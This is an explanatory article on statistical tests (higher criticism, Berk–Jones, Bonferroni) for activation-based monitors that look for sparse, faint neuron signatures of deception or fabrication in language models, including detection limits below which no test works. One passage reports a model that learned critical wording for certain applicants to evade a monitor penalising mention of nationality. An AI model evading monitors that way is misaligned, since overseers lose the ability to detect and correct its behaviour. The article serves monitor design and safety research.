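# Detecting sparse, faint signatures of unwanted behaviour across thousands of neurons

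## What is a monitor looking for among thousands of neurons?

A monitor is a system that checks what an AI model is doing and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Many monitors read the model's answers and the reasoning it writes down before giving them. But a model can do part of its work without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He gives this as a reason to build monitors that inspect the numbers inside the model.

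An unwanted behaviour may leave only a small trace in those numbers. A few dozen out of several thousand may each be a little higher than usual, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Statisticians have studied this kind of problem in detail, mostly for uses unrelated to language models, and have worked out when such a trace is detectable at all and which tests can detect it.

"Unwanted cognition" is shorthand for the internal activity that accompanies behaviour such as deception or fabrication. Fabrication means inventing facts, as when a model confidently names the manufacturer of a nonexistent medicine.

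### Neurons, activations and the reference set

A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens. For each token it passes a list of numbers, x, through a stack of layers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, write out what happens in the feed-forward part of a layer. The model multiplies x by two learned matrices, applies a non-linear function σ to one of the results, and multiplies the two results together entry by entry:

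z = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x

Each position in the list z is a neuron, and the number in that position, for a given input, is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the running state that later layers use (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

Other researchers work with the coordinates of a layer's output. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) call these coordinates nodes in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, and the model OPT 6.7B has 4,096 of them in each of its 32 layers. The difference hardly matters for the statistics, since an input produces a list of n numbers in both cases, so "neuron" can refer to either.

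A single high activation is weak evidence of anything. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes the name "John" in two unrelated settings, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is easy enough to interpret, but its firing doesn't show whether the conversation is about hacking or scripture.

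Nor does a raw activation mean much until one knows what is normal for that neuron. For this a monitor needs a reference set, a collection of inputs that its builders believe to be free of the unwanted behaviour. Suppose that over the reference set a neuron has an average activation of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and that on a new input its activation is 0.62. Its standardised score is then

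X = (0.62 − 0.40) / 0.10 = 2.2

so the activation lies 2.2 standard deviations above normal. If normal scores follow the standard normal distribution, written N(0,1), a score of 2.2 or more turns up about 1.4% of the time. That figure, 0.014, is the p-value: the chance, under normal behaviour, of a value at least as extreme as the one observed.

Real activations can deviate from the assumed bell curve. Rateike and colleagues note that activation distributions can be highly skewed, and they instead compute p-values by ranking each new activation among the same neuron's reference activations. They also found that activations can be unusually low as well as unusually high, in which case a monitor needs p-values that count both.

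A p-value must be valid, however it is obtained. Hemerik's textbook *Multiple Testing* (2026) calls a p-value valid if, under normal behaviour, it falls at or below every level c with probability at most c. Ideally, the p-value is exactly uniform between 0 and 1, so 5% of p-values under normal behaviour fall below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01.

### One alarm, thousands of p-values

A monitor that reads 4,096 neurons gets 4,096 p-values for each input and must combine them into a single decision. It tests the global null hypothesis, which is that no neuron has shifted from its normal behaviour on that input. Its false alarm rate is the chance that it raises an alarm when the global null is true, and its power is the chance that it raises one when the signature is present. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a monitor that checks a million harmless inputs produces about 10,000 false alarms. The absence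 of an alarm also proves little because, as Hemerik stresses, failing to reject a hypothesis does not show that it is true.

Raising an alarm whenever any neuron's p-value falls below 0.05 is useless, because the alarm would go off on almost every input. Even on an ordinary input, about 205 of the 4,096 neurons will have p-values that small.

Those small p-values are not necessarily worthless. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) retells a story that the statistician John Tukey used to make this point in his 1976 class notes at Princeton. A young psychologist runs 250 hypothesis tests and is proud to find 11 of them significant at the 5% level. A senior researcher points out that chance alone would be expected to produce 12.5, slightly more than the psychologist found.

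Tukey turned the senior researcher's remark into a test of its own, by asking how far the number of significant results lies from the number that chance predicts, in units of the chance variation:

√250 × (11/250 − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

Donoho and Jin (2015) give this score as −0.43 in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more would show that the tests as a whole are significant.

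If 20 of the psychologist's tests had been significant, the score would have been about 2.2, and the psychologist could fairly have said that there was at least one real effect somewhere in the project. But chance would still account for 12 or so of the 20 results, and there would be no good way to tell which ones.

The same arithmetic applies to neurons. If 4,096 neurons vary independently, about 205 p-values will fall below 0.05 on a normal input, with a standard deviation of about 14. A count of 233 therefore gives a score just above 2, even if no single neuron looks remarkable. If the neurons tend to rise and fall together, the count can vary much more on harmless inputs. The 0.05 cut-off is arbitrary, and the higher criticism test, which takes its name from Tukey, searches over many cut-offs for the largest excess.

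### Dense, loud, or sparse and faint

To say when a count of this sort beats other tests, one needs a model of the signature. The usual one is simple. On a normal input every neuron's score is ordinary noise. When the signature is present, most scores are still ordinary noise, but a small fraction of them come from a bell curve that has moved upwards. In symbols, for neurons i = 1, …, n:

- under the global null, X_i ~ N(0, 1)
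- with the signature present, X_i ~ (1 − ε) N(0, 1) + ε N(μ, 1)

Here ε is the fraction of neurons that have shifted and μ is the size of the shift, in standard deviations of a neuron's normal activity. With n = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, about 41 neurons have shifted. Statisticians call the second line a mixture because each score comes from one of two distributions, and we can't observe which one.

The model assumes normal noise, independent neurons, and the same upward shift in every affected neuron. Donoho and Jin chose equal shifts as a special case that they could analyse precisely, and there is no reason to expect them in a real network. The model is useful because it separates rarity (ε) from strength (μ). One use Donoho and Jin had in mind was detecting covert radio communications, where a few frequencies carry slightly more power than usual and the frequencies in use may change from one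 period to the next. Detecting a signature scattered among neurons is much the same problem.

Three simple tests show how much the shape of the signature matters. A monitor could add up all the scores, look only at the largest, or count those above a cut-off, say 3. The table gives the power of each test against three invented signatures among 4,096 neurons, with every alarm threshold set for a false alarm rate of about 1%. The figures are calculated from the model with independent neurons, not measured on a network.

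| Signature | Neurons shifted | Shift μ | Sum | Largest score | Count above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,048 | 0.2 | nearly 100% | 2% | 11% |
| Loud | 1 | 8 | 1% | nearly 100% | 3% |
| Sparse and faint | 40 | 2 | 14% | 19% | 52% |

The sum of 4,096 normal scores has a standard deviation of 64 (the square root of 4,096). The dense signature adds about 410 to the sum, more than six standard deviations, so it is easy to detect there even though no single neuron has moved enough to notice. The loud neuron adds only 8, which is too little to stand out in the sum. It is easy to detect from the largest score instead, because the largest of 4,096 scores on a normal input is typically about 3.6.

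Both tests usually miss the sparse, faint signature. Its 40 neurons add 80 to the sum, which is only 1.25 standard deviations. Their individual scores are around 2, well inside the range that thousands of normal neurons cover by chance, and few reach the 4.57 that the largest score needs to trigger an alarm. The signature is easier to detect by counting high scores. A normal input has between five and six scores above 3 on average, and an input with the signature has nearly twelve. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of counting, because 3 is a good cut-off for this particular signature and someone building a real monitor wouldn't know to choose it.

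A theorem in *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) explains this pattern. The paper compares using the largest score with adding up the squared scores, which keeps upward and downward shifts from cancelling. When the number of scores, n, is large, adding up is essentially the best method if at least about √n scores have shifted, and the largest score is best if no more than about n^(1/4) have. Between those limits, both methods are suboptimal and sometimes powerless. With 4,096 neurons, the limits are 64 and 8, but these are only a rough guide because the theorem describes what happens as n grows without bound. Even between these limits, some signatures are too faint for any test to detect, and a curve called the detection boundary marks where that happens.

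### Detecting, identifying, recognising

An alarm from such a test means that the scores, taken together, look abnormal, but it does not identify which neurons have shifted. In the sparse example, nearly twelve neurons score above 3, but five or six of them are ordinary, and about 34 of the 40 shifted neurons fall below that cut-off. The list of high scorers is therefore a poor guide to the signature, even when the alarm is correct.

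Detecting that something has shifted is easier than identifying the neurons responsible. Hemerik notes that, in general, one can sometimes reject the global null hypothesis without being able to reject the hypothesis for any individual member. Donoho and Jin's map of rarity and strength likewise has a region where one can detect a signature but cannot estimate the individual shifts. Detection alone may be enough for a monitor whose alarm holds back an output or calls in a human reviewer, but an engineer who wants to switch off the responsible neurons also needs to know which ones they are.

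Recognising a known behaviour is a separate task that requires labelled examples of it. Gao and colleagues collected 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They then trained a classifier to use the neurons' activity to distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones. Classifiers of this kind are known as probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score on a task.

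A test of the global null needs only the reference set. Rateike and colleagues, for instance, gave their method true sentences as a reference and no labelled false ones. However, an alarm from such a test doesn't show what caused it. A harmless request in a language missing from the reference set might also shift many neurons.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples of deception they can label with confidence. They define strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in someone in order to accomplish some outcome, which excludes honest error and hallucination. Calling an output deceptive therefore requires claims about what the model believes and wants. Some monitors can be built without labelled examples, but measuring how often they catch deception still requires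 labels.

An alarm from a test that counts unusual activations is a statistical sign that a model's activity is abnormal, but it doesn't show what the model intends. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a separate monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to conceal something, or it may have picked up a reflex, which Smith and colleagues think is more likely in such a narrow setting. The test could raise the same alarm in either case. To tell a plan from a reflex, they suggest putting the model in closely related situations, trying to change what it believes, and measuring how its actions change.

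## How faint and how rare can a signature be before no test can find it?

Suppose ten of 4,096 neurons have shifted. If each has moved by half a standard deviation, no test can find the signature, but if each has moved by six, almost any test can. The statistician Yuri Ingster worked out where between these extremes detection becomes possible for the mixture model, in which the scores are independent and a fraction ε of them have moved up by μ. Donoho and Jin credit him with the first proof and Jin with a later, independent one. The limit applies even when ε and μ are known in advance and only the identities of the shifted neurons are unknown.

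What follows is theorems about that model and calculations from it. None of the figures are measurements on a network.

### Putting rarity and strength on one scale

If ε and μ stay fixed while the number of neurons n grows, every signature eventually becomes detectable, which makes for an uninformative theory. Ingster's approach keeps the problem hard by letting the signature become rarer as n grows, with a shift that increases just fast enough to compensate:

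ε = n^(−β), μ = √(2r log n)

Here log is the natural logarithm. The exponent β measures rarity. The number of shifted neurons is k = nε = n^(1−β), so β = 1/2 means √n neurons (64 out of 4,096) and β = 1 means one neuron. The number r measures strength, and at r = 1 the shift equals √(2 log n), which for large n is about the highest of n normal scores. For n = 4,096, this shift is 4.08. The previous section's signature, with 40 neurons shifted by 2, has β = 0.56 and r = 0.24.

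The detection boundary is the curve r = ρ*(β), where

- ρ*(β) = β − 1/2 for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4
- ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1−β))² for 3/4 < β < 1

If r is above ρ*(β), the sum of the best test's false alarm rate and miss rate tends to 0 as n grows. If r is below ρ*(β), the sum tends to 1 for every test. A monitor that ignored the activations and raised alarms at random would also have a sum of 1, so below the boundary any advantage from reading the neurons disappears as n grows.

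The curve also appears in several related problems. *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026) recovers it as a limiting case for sorting items into classes using a few useful features among many useless ones. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) applies this kind of theory to language models, though not to their neurons. It derives limits on audits for benchmark contamination and describes the statistics behind its boundary as classical, citing Ingster, as well as Donoho and Jin.

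### Why detection is possible above the boundary

One half of the result can be shown with little more than a count of the scores above a cut-off of √(2q log n), where q is between r and 1. A normal score exceeds the cut-off with probability roughly n^(−q), ignoring factors that grow only like powers of log n. A normal input therefore has about n^(1−q) scores above the cut-off, and that count varies by about its square root, n^((1−q)/2).

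A shifted neuron has less far to go. It exceeds the cut-off with probability of about n^(−(√q−√r)²), and there are n^(1−β) such neurons. Dividing the extra scores by the chance variation gives

excess ≈ n^(1−β) · n^(−(√q−√r)²) / n^((1−q)/2) = n^((1+q)/2 − β − (√q−√r)²)

If the exponent is positive, the excess grows without limit and the signature can eventually be detected from the count, but if it is negative, the excess shrinks to zero.

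We now choose q to maximise the exponent. The maximum is at q = 4r, where the exponent equals r − (β − 1/2). This is positive exactly when r > β − 1/2, which is the first piece of the boundary. But this choice is only useful while 4r ≤ 1, because normal neurons almost never score above √(2 log n), so raising q above 1 gains nothing. When r > 1/4, the best choice is therefore q = 1. The exponent is then (1−β) − (1−√r)², which is positive exactly when r > (1 − √(1−β))², the second piece of the boundary.

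To complete the proof, Donoho and Jin check that the count on an input with the signature rarely falls far below its average. They also show that a monitor can search over many cut-offs without being given the right one, because the largest excess that chance produces grows extremely slowly, like √(2 log log n). The higher criticism test can therefore reach the boundary without using the values of β or r.

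No single cut-off works for every signature. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) explains that each cut-off has its own detection boundary, and the overall boundary is their lower envelope. A test that omits the mild cut-offs loses a little power against the less rare signatures, but one that omits the strict cut-offs cannot detect the rarest signatures, however strong they are. For example, suppose a monitor only counts p-values below 0.01. Among 4,096 independent neurons, about 41 would fall below that cut-off by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.4. Three shifted neurons can add at most 3 to the count, about half a standard deviation, even if their activations are enormous.

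### Looking at twice the shift

The choice q = 4r puts the cut-off at 2μ, which is a better place to look for neurons shifted by μ than around μ, where most of their scores are. Few shifted neurons score as high as 2μ, but normal neurons become scarce much faster than shifted ones as scores rise.

In the example of the 40 neurons shifted by 2, a score of 2 is about 7 times as likely to come from a given shifted neuron as from a given normal one, and a score of 4 is about 400 times as likely. But high scores are rare, so the monitor has fewer to count. The table shows this trade-off.

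| Cut-off | Scores above it on a normal input | Chance variation | Extra scores with the signature | Extra ÷ variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 93 | 9.5 | 19 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 4.0 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 2.5 |

With 4,096 neurons, the best cut-off is about 3.4, well above μ = 2 but still below 2μ = 4. The gap between 3.4 and 4 comes from logarithmic factors that the derivation ignored, and it shrinks as n grows.

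This also means the most extreme scores can be the wrong place to look. Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that for signatures in the range 1/2 < β < 3/4, the smallest p-values may carry no information about whether a signature is present. These usually come from neurons that haven't shifted, and the evidence lies in a modest surplus of moderately small p-values further down the list.

### Why every test fails below it

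The other half of the result has to cover every possible test. It uses the likelihood ratio L, which is the probability of the observed scores with the signature present divided by their probability under the global null. If L is nearly always close to 1 on normal inputs, the scores have almost the same distribution with or without the signature, so no test can tell the two cases apart.

A short chain of steps turns this into a bound.

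1. For any test, power minus false alarm rate is the difference between two probabilities of the same event, the alarm. It can't exceed half the average of |L − 1| on normal inputs.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most √(E[L²] − 1), where E denotes an average over normal inputs.
3. For one neuron with score x, the likelihood ratio is 1 − ε + ε e^(μx − μ²/2), and the average of its square works out to 1 + ε²(e^(μ²) − 1). The neurons are independent, so for all n of them the average is this number to the power n.

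Therefore, for every test,

power − false alarm rate ≤ ½ √((1 + ε²(e^(μ²) − 1))^n − 1)

The right-hand side is close to zero whenever nε²(e^(μ²) − 1) is. This quantity is approximately the chi-square distance between the two situations. In the theory's scaling, e^(μ²) equals n^(2r), so the distance behaves like n^(1 − 2β + 2r), which tends to zero exactly when r < β − 1/2. For β up to 3/4, there is therefore no gap between the region where detection is possible and the region where it is impossible.

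*On combinatorial testing problems* (Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues, 2010) gives a version for exactly k shifted neurons that shows more clearly why tests fail. Let Z be the number of neurons shared by two random sets of k. The average of L² equals the average of e^(μ²Z). Two random sets of ten among 4,096 share only 0.024 neurons on average, so a test must allow for a vast number of almost entirely different signatures, and the evidence for any one of them gets lost among the rest. Each shared neuron multiplies the term by e^(μ²), so a larger shift can make up for a small overlap.

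### What changes for the rarest signatures

When β exceeds 3/4, the chi-square distance still gives a valid bound, but not a sharp one. With three shifted neurons among 4,096, it rules out detection only below μ = 2.47, while the detection boundary is at μ = 2.60.

The cause is the same factor of two that moved the best cut-off. The contributions to e^(μ²) form a bell curve centred at 2μ. When 2μ exceeds √(2 log n), most of the distance comes from scores so high that they practically never occur in a sample of n. These scores raise the average of L² but don't help any real test detect the signature.

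The fix is to leave out scores above √(2 log n). The distance then behaves like n raised to the power 2[(1−β) − (1−√r)²], and the number of shifted neurons that score above the cutoff behaves like n raised to half that power. Both vanish when r < (1 − √(1−β))², so scores above and below the cutoff stop providing evidence at the same value of r.

*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) avoids the problem by using the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two probability densities. A rare but highly informative score then counts in proportion to its likelihood ratio, not the square of that ratio, so it can't dominate the total. Detection is possible when this distance for a single score shrinks more slowly than 1/n and impossible when it shrinks faster, so one calculation covers both pieces of the boundary.

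### When the neurons can also be identified

In a third region, above the line r = β, we can identify the shifted neurons as well as detect that they exist. This line follows from the counting argument. If a cut-off has q between β and r, nearly all the shifted neurons exceed it, because q is below r. About n^(1−q) normal neurons also exceed it, far fewer than the n^(1−β) shifted ones, because q is above β. A list of all the neurons above the cut-off therefore contains most of the signature and few normal neurons.

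*Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) describes an intermediate region in which some but not all of the signals can be reliably separated from noise. In the mixture model, this region begins at r = (1 − √(1−β))², where the highest scores start to come mostly from shifted neurons. For β above 3/4, this threshold coincides with the detection boundary. For less rare signatures, the detection boundary is lower, and between the two a monitor can detect that some neurons have shifted but can't confidently identify any particular one.

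### The boundary for 4,096 neurons

Written in terms of n and k, the boundaries become simple enough to work out on a calculator:

- detection, for k between n^(1/4) and √n: μ = √(log(n/k²))
- detection, for smaller k: μ = √(2 log n) − √(2 log k)
- identification of nearly all the neurons: μ = √(2 log(n/k))

The second line means that the highest of k shifted scores, which is about μ + √(2 log k), has to reach the level of the highest normal score.

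| Shifted neurons k | Rarity β | Detection boundary | Identification boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | μ = 2.6 | μ = 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.72 | μ = 1.9 | μ = 3.5 |
| 40 | 0.56 | μ = 1.0 | μ = 3.0 |

Increasing the number of shifted neurons helps detection much more than identification. When forty neurons shift instead of three, each needs to move only about 40% as far for a test to detect the signature, but nearly 80% as far for a test to identify which neurons shifted.

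Reading more neurons helps only if the signature extends to them. The 32 layers of OPT 6.7B have 131,072 neurons. If only ten neurons have shifted, all in one layer, reading the whole model instead of just that layer raises the detection boundary from 1.9 to 2.7. If ten have shifted in every layer, the boundary drops to 0.5. That last figure is optimistic because it is calculated as if the layers were independent, when in fact each layer computes its activations from those of the layers before it.

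All these numbers come from a theory that assumes very large n. With a few thousand neurons, the change from failure to success is gradual, both for detection and for identification. The signature of 40 neurons shifted by 2 has twice the shift required at the detection boundary, but counting scores above 3 detected it only about half the time at a false alarm rate of 1%. Ten neurons shifted by 3.5 are right on the identification line, and a cut-off at 3.5 catches about five of them along with one normal neuron.

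Donoho and Jin showed by calculation that detection can improve very slowly as the number of scores grows. For a signature with β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, which is above the boundary, the excess at the cut-off 2μ is 1.64 standard deviations with a million scores and 2.29 with ten billion. Even the second figure is below 2.50, their approximation for the largest excess that a search over cut-offs would find by chance. Their later review is more encouraging, and reports numerical studies in which the zone between nearly impossible and fairly reliable detection is narrow for reasonably large n. A designer with 4,096 neurons would be wise to give up below the boundary and to expect good detection only some way above it.

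### A limit that needs no large n

The inequality derived above holds for any number of neurons, so it applies directly at n = 4,096. If k = 10 and μ = 1, then ε = 10/4,096 and nε²(e^(μ²) − 1) = (100/4,096) × 1.718 = 0.042. The bound is ½√(e^0.042 − 1), or about 0.10. Any test with a false alarm rate of 1% therefore detects this signature at most 11% of the time, however much computing power it uses, and that is too low for a useful monitor.

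The bound also gives the value of μ below which no test can reach a given performance. For power to exceed the false alarm rate by more than 10 percentage points, the shift μ must be at least 1.7 for three neurons, 0.98 for ten and 0.31 for forty. For a gap of more than 50 points, it must be at least 2.4, 1.8 and 1.0. These last values are close to the detection boundaries of 2.6, 1.9 and 1.0, which is some evidence that the asymptotic curve is roughly accurate for a few thousand neurons.

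A signature that passes the bound is not guaranteed to be detectable. For 40 neurons shifted by 2, the right-hand side is far above 1, so the bound doesn't restrict the power, and simulations are needed to find out whether a test does well. The bound also assumes that the shifted neurons are equally likely to be anywhere and that the noise is independent. A monitor can do better than the bound allows if it is designed to watch the right neurons or, in some cases, if it uses correlations between neurons.

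### What pooling several inputs buys

A signature too faint to detect on one input may be detectable over many. Suppose a monitor adds up each neuron's scores over m inputs and divides by √m, which keeps the standard deviation of an unaffected neuron at 1. If the behaviour is present on every input and shifts the same neurons each time, the shift grows from μ to μ√m. Chan (2023) uses this scaling in *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting* to extend the detection boundary to sums of several observations per unit.

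The behaviour will often be present on only a fraction π of the inputs. The average shift per input is then πμ, so

pooled shift = πμ√m

The pooled shift is proportional to the fraction π of inputs that carry the behaviour, but it grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, m. If 1% of 10,000 inputs carry the behaviour, the pooled shift is 0.01 × 100 × μ = μ, the same as on one affected input. Pooling produces a larger shift than one affected input only when m is larger than 1/π².

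A shift of 0.5 in each of ten neurons is too faint to detect from one input. Raising it to the boundary of 1.9 requires pooling about 15 inputs if all of them carry the behaviour, 60 if half do, 1,500 if a tenth do, and nearly 150,000 if 1% do. Pooling is therefore much better suited to monitoring a single long task in which a model may be misbehaving throughout than to searching mixed traffic for an occasional incident. In the example of 10,000 inputs, 100 are affected, which is exactly √m. When fewer than √m are affected, adding up all the inputs is no longer the best method, for the same reason that adding up neurons isn't when fewer than about √n have shifted.

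The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent and that each neuron's normal average is known exactly. An average estimated from M reference inputs has an error of about 1/√M standard deviations. Pooling m inputs magnifies this error along with the signal, and raises the variance of a normal neuron's pooled score from 1 to 1 + m/M. Pooling 10,000 inputs against a reference set of 1,000 gives a variance of 11, so normal neurons will appear to have large shifts.

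Pooling a handful of inputs does not bring the scores close enough to normal for the standard boundary to apply. Chan found that when the number of observations in each sum grows only as fast as log n, the boundary still depends on the distribution of the individual observations. Chan also found that when some units have many more observations than others, discarding the units with few observations can make a test more powerful.

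### Beyond equal shifts and bell curves

Cai and Wu extended the theory beyond equal shifts and Gaussian noise to almost any pair of distributions, one for unshifted neurons and one for shifted ones.

Their result is a general form of the counting argument. Look at the scores whose p-value is about n^(−s), and write the likelihood ratio there, for a shifted neuron against a normal one, as n^(γ(s)). The function γ records how telling such a score is. The rarest detectable signature then has

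β* = 1/2 + the largest value of γ(s) − s + min(s, 1)/2 over all s ≥ 0

or β* = 1/2 if that largest value is negative. For equal shifts in normal noise the formula reproduces Ingster's curve. It requires γ to settle down to a limit as n grows, and Cai and Wu construct examples in which no single boundary exists because it doesn't. Under similar conditions for normal noise, they prove that higher criticism still reaches the boundary.

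Several special cases matter for a monitor.

If each affected neuron is equally likely to move up or down, the detection boundary for β > 1/2 stays the same. When more than about √n neurons have shifted, a signature with a consistent direction is much easier to detect than one with mixed directions, because its shifts don't cancel in a sum.

The boundary is lower when the affected neurons' scores also become more variable. If σ² is the variance of those scores, compared with 1 for unaffected neurons, then for ten affected neurons among 4,096, raising σ² from 1 to 1.5 lowers the boundary from 1.9 to 1.5, and reducing it to 0.5 raises the boundary to 2.4. Detection is possible even when the average shift is zero, because a few neurons may happen to have large shifts. Arias-Castro and colleagues consider shifts drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation τ, and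 put the boundary at τ = √(β/(1−β)), which is 1.6 for ten neurons.

Rare signatures are much harder to find when normal neurons regularly produce extreme values. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, produces them far more often than a bell curve does. With Laplace noise, once a score is above μ, a higher one is no stronger evidence of a signature, and the best place to look is at μ. Donoho and Jin had already found the boundary for this case, 2(β − 1/2) on a suitably adjusted scale of strength, and the general formula agrees with it. For ten neurons among 4,096, the boundary corresponds to a shift of 2.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.9 for bell-curve noise. For three neurons, it corresponds to 4.3, compared with 2.6.

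If the shifts vary in size up to some maximum, Cai and Wu show that the boundary depends only on that maximum, not on the proportion of neurons that reach it. This large-n result could mislead someone building a monitor. Suppose 40 neurons have shifted, but 36 of them by a negligible amount. In the limit, counting four neurons instead of 40 makes no difference to β. At n = 4,096, however, the signature is in effect one of four neurons, and the boundary is 2.4 rather than the 1.0 for 40 equal shifts.

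## How do the Bonferroni, higher criticism and Berk–Jones tests work?

The detection boundary marks what the best possible test can do when ε and μ are known. A monitor knows neither, so it needs a test that works from the p-values alone. The Bonferroni, higher criticism and Berk–Jones tests all start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest:

p(1) ≤ p(2) ≤ … ≤ p(n)

If the global null is true, the expected number of p-values at or below p(i) is about n·p(i). The observed number is i. The three tests differ in which ranks i they use and in their criterion for when i is too large compared with n·p(i).

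### A list to try them on

Take an invented list for 4,096 neurons. Its twenty smallest p-values, in hundred-thousandths, are

6, 12, 19, 25, 32, 40, 47, 55, 63, 70, 79, 87, 96, 105, 113, 122, 132, 141, 150, 160

so p(1) = 0.00006 and p(20) = 0.0016. The other 4,076 lie at even intervals between 0.0016 and 1. Chance predicts 4,096 × 0.0016 = 6.6 p-values of 0.0016 or less, and the list has 20. Forty neurons shifted by 2.5 would produce about that many, though usually with a few more extreme values among them.

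Tukey's count at the 0.05 cut-off would not detect the excess. The list has 217 p-values below 0.05, only 0.9 standard deviations more than the 205 expected by chance.

### Bonferroni: only the smallest p-value

The Bonferroni test raises an alarm if

p(1) ≤ α/n

where α is the false alarm rate. For α = 1% the cut-off is 0.01/4,096, or 0.0000024. The smallest p-value on the list is about 25 times too large, so there is no alarm. It isn't even unusual: the smallest of 4,096 independent p-values is 0.00006 or less on 22% of normal inputs.

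When there is no signal, each neuron's p-value has a chance of at most α/n of falling below the cut-off. The chance that at least one of the n p-values does so can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the test's false alarm rate is at most α. This argument doesn't require independence. When p-values come from one-sided scores, the smallest p-value corresponds to the largest score, so statisticians also call this the maximum or "max" test.

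The Bonferroni test uses only the smallest of the 4,096 p-values. This discards any evidence in the rest, but it means that an alarm points to a particular neuron whose activation was too extreme.

### Higher criticism: the largest standardised excess

Higher criticism applies Tukey's score at every p-value in the lower part of the list and keeps the largest result:

HC = max over i of √n (i/n − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i)))

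The search usually runs over ranks up to n/2. Multiplying top and bottom by √n gives a form that is easier to read, (i − n·p(i)) / √(n·p(i)(1 − p(i))), which is the excess count divided by its standard deviation under the global null. At rank 20 the steps are:

1. The expected count is 4,096 × 0.0016 = 6.55.
2. The excess is 20 − 6.55 = 13.45.
3. The standard deviation is √(6.55 × 0.9984) = 2.56.
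4. The score is 13.45/2.56 = 5.26.

No other rank on the list scores higher, so HC = 5.26.

Whether that triggers an alarm depends on which version of the test the monitor uses. *Higher Criticism* (Li and Siegmund, 2015) gives thresholds for 5,000 p-values, close enough to 4,096 for this purpose. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold for the formula above is 10.0, and the list's score is well below that.

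That threshold is high almost entirely because of the rank 1 term. Donoho and Jin show that on normal inputs this term behaves like 1/√E − √E, where E follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The chance that it exceeds a large value t is about 1/t², so it is above 10 on about 1% of normal inputs. It reaches 10 when the smallest p-value is about 0.0000024, which is also the Bonferroni cut-off. At this false alarm rate, plain higher criticism is therefore roughly the Bonferroni test plus a very demanding test of the other ranks.

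Donoho and Jin therefore proposed a modified version, HC⁺, which skips every p-value below 1/n. Here that removes the first three values on the list. The maximum is still 5.26, but the 1% threshold drops to 3.98, so the test raises an alarm.

Another version, from 2008, divides by √((i/n)(1 − i/n)) instead. Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013) point out in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* that this amounts to measuring how far the i-th smallest p-value lies below its expected position, in units of that p-value's standard deviation. On the list, this version gives 3.01 at rank 20. Its scores are on a different scale from those of the other versions, so it needs its own threshold.

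### Berk–Jones: how improbable is the excess?

Dividing by a standard deviation makes sense when counts follow a bell curve. But when the count expected by chance is 0.25 or 6.6, the distribution is skewed, and large excesses are more common than the bell curve implies. The Berk–Jones test instead uses the binomial distribution directly.

Under the global null, the number of p-values at or below a fixed cut-off t is binomial, with n trials and success probability t. Suppose the true probability were instead i/n, the fraction actually found. The logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods, with t set to p(i), is

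LR(i) = i log(i / (n·p(i))) + (n − i) log((1 − i/n) / (1 − p(i)))

BJ is the largest LR(i) over ranks where p(i) is smaller than i/n. At rank 20, the first term is 20 × log(20/6.55) = 22.31 and the second is 4,076 × log(0.99512/0.9984) = −13.42, for a total of 8.89. Li and Siegmund report the test on the scale √(2·LR), which behaves roughly like a normal score. On that scale the list gives 4.22, which is above the 1% threshold of 3.57, so the test raises an alarm.

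They also give a modified version that replaces the second term with −(i − n·p(i)). They derive it by treating the small p-values as events that arrive at random, at a constant rate under the global null and at a higher rate near zero when a signature is present. At rank 20, the modification lowers the value only from 8.89 to 8.87.

Both formulas approximate something a computer can work out exactly. The i-th smallest of n independent uniform p-values follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution. The exact Berk–Jones test computes, for each rank, the chance of a value as small as the one observed, and takes the smallest:

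M⁺ = min over i of P(Beta(i, n − i + 1) ≤ p(i))

The 20th smallest of 4,096 p-values is 0.0049 on average. The chance that it is 0.0016 or less equals the chance of at least 20 successes in 4,096 trials with success probability 0.0016, which is 0.000018. According to Moscovich and colleagues, Berk and Jones defined this exact version in 1979 and proposed the likelihood ratio as an approximation, because software for computing Beta tail probabilities was not widespread at the time. The approximation became known as the Berk–Jones statistic.

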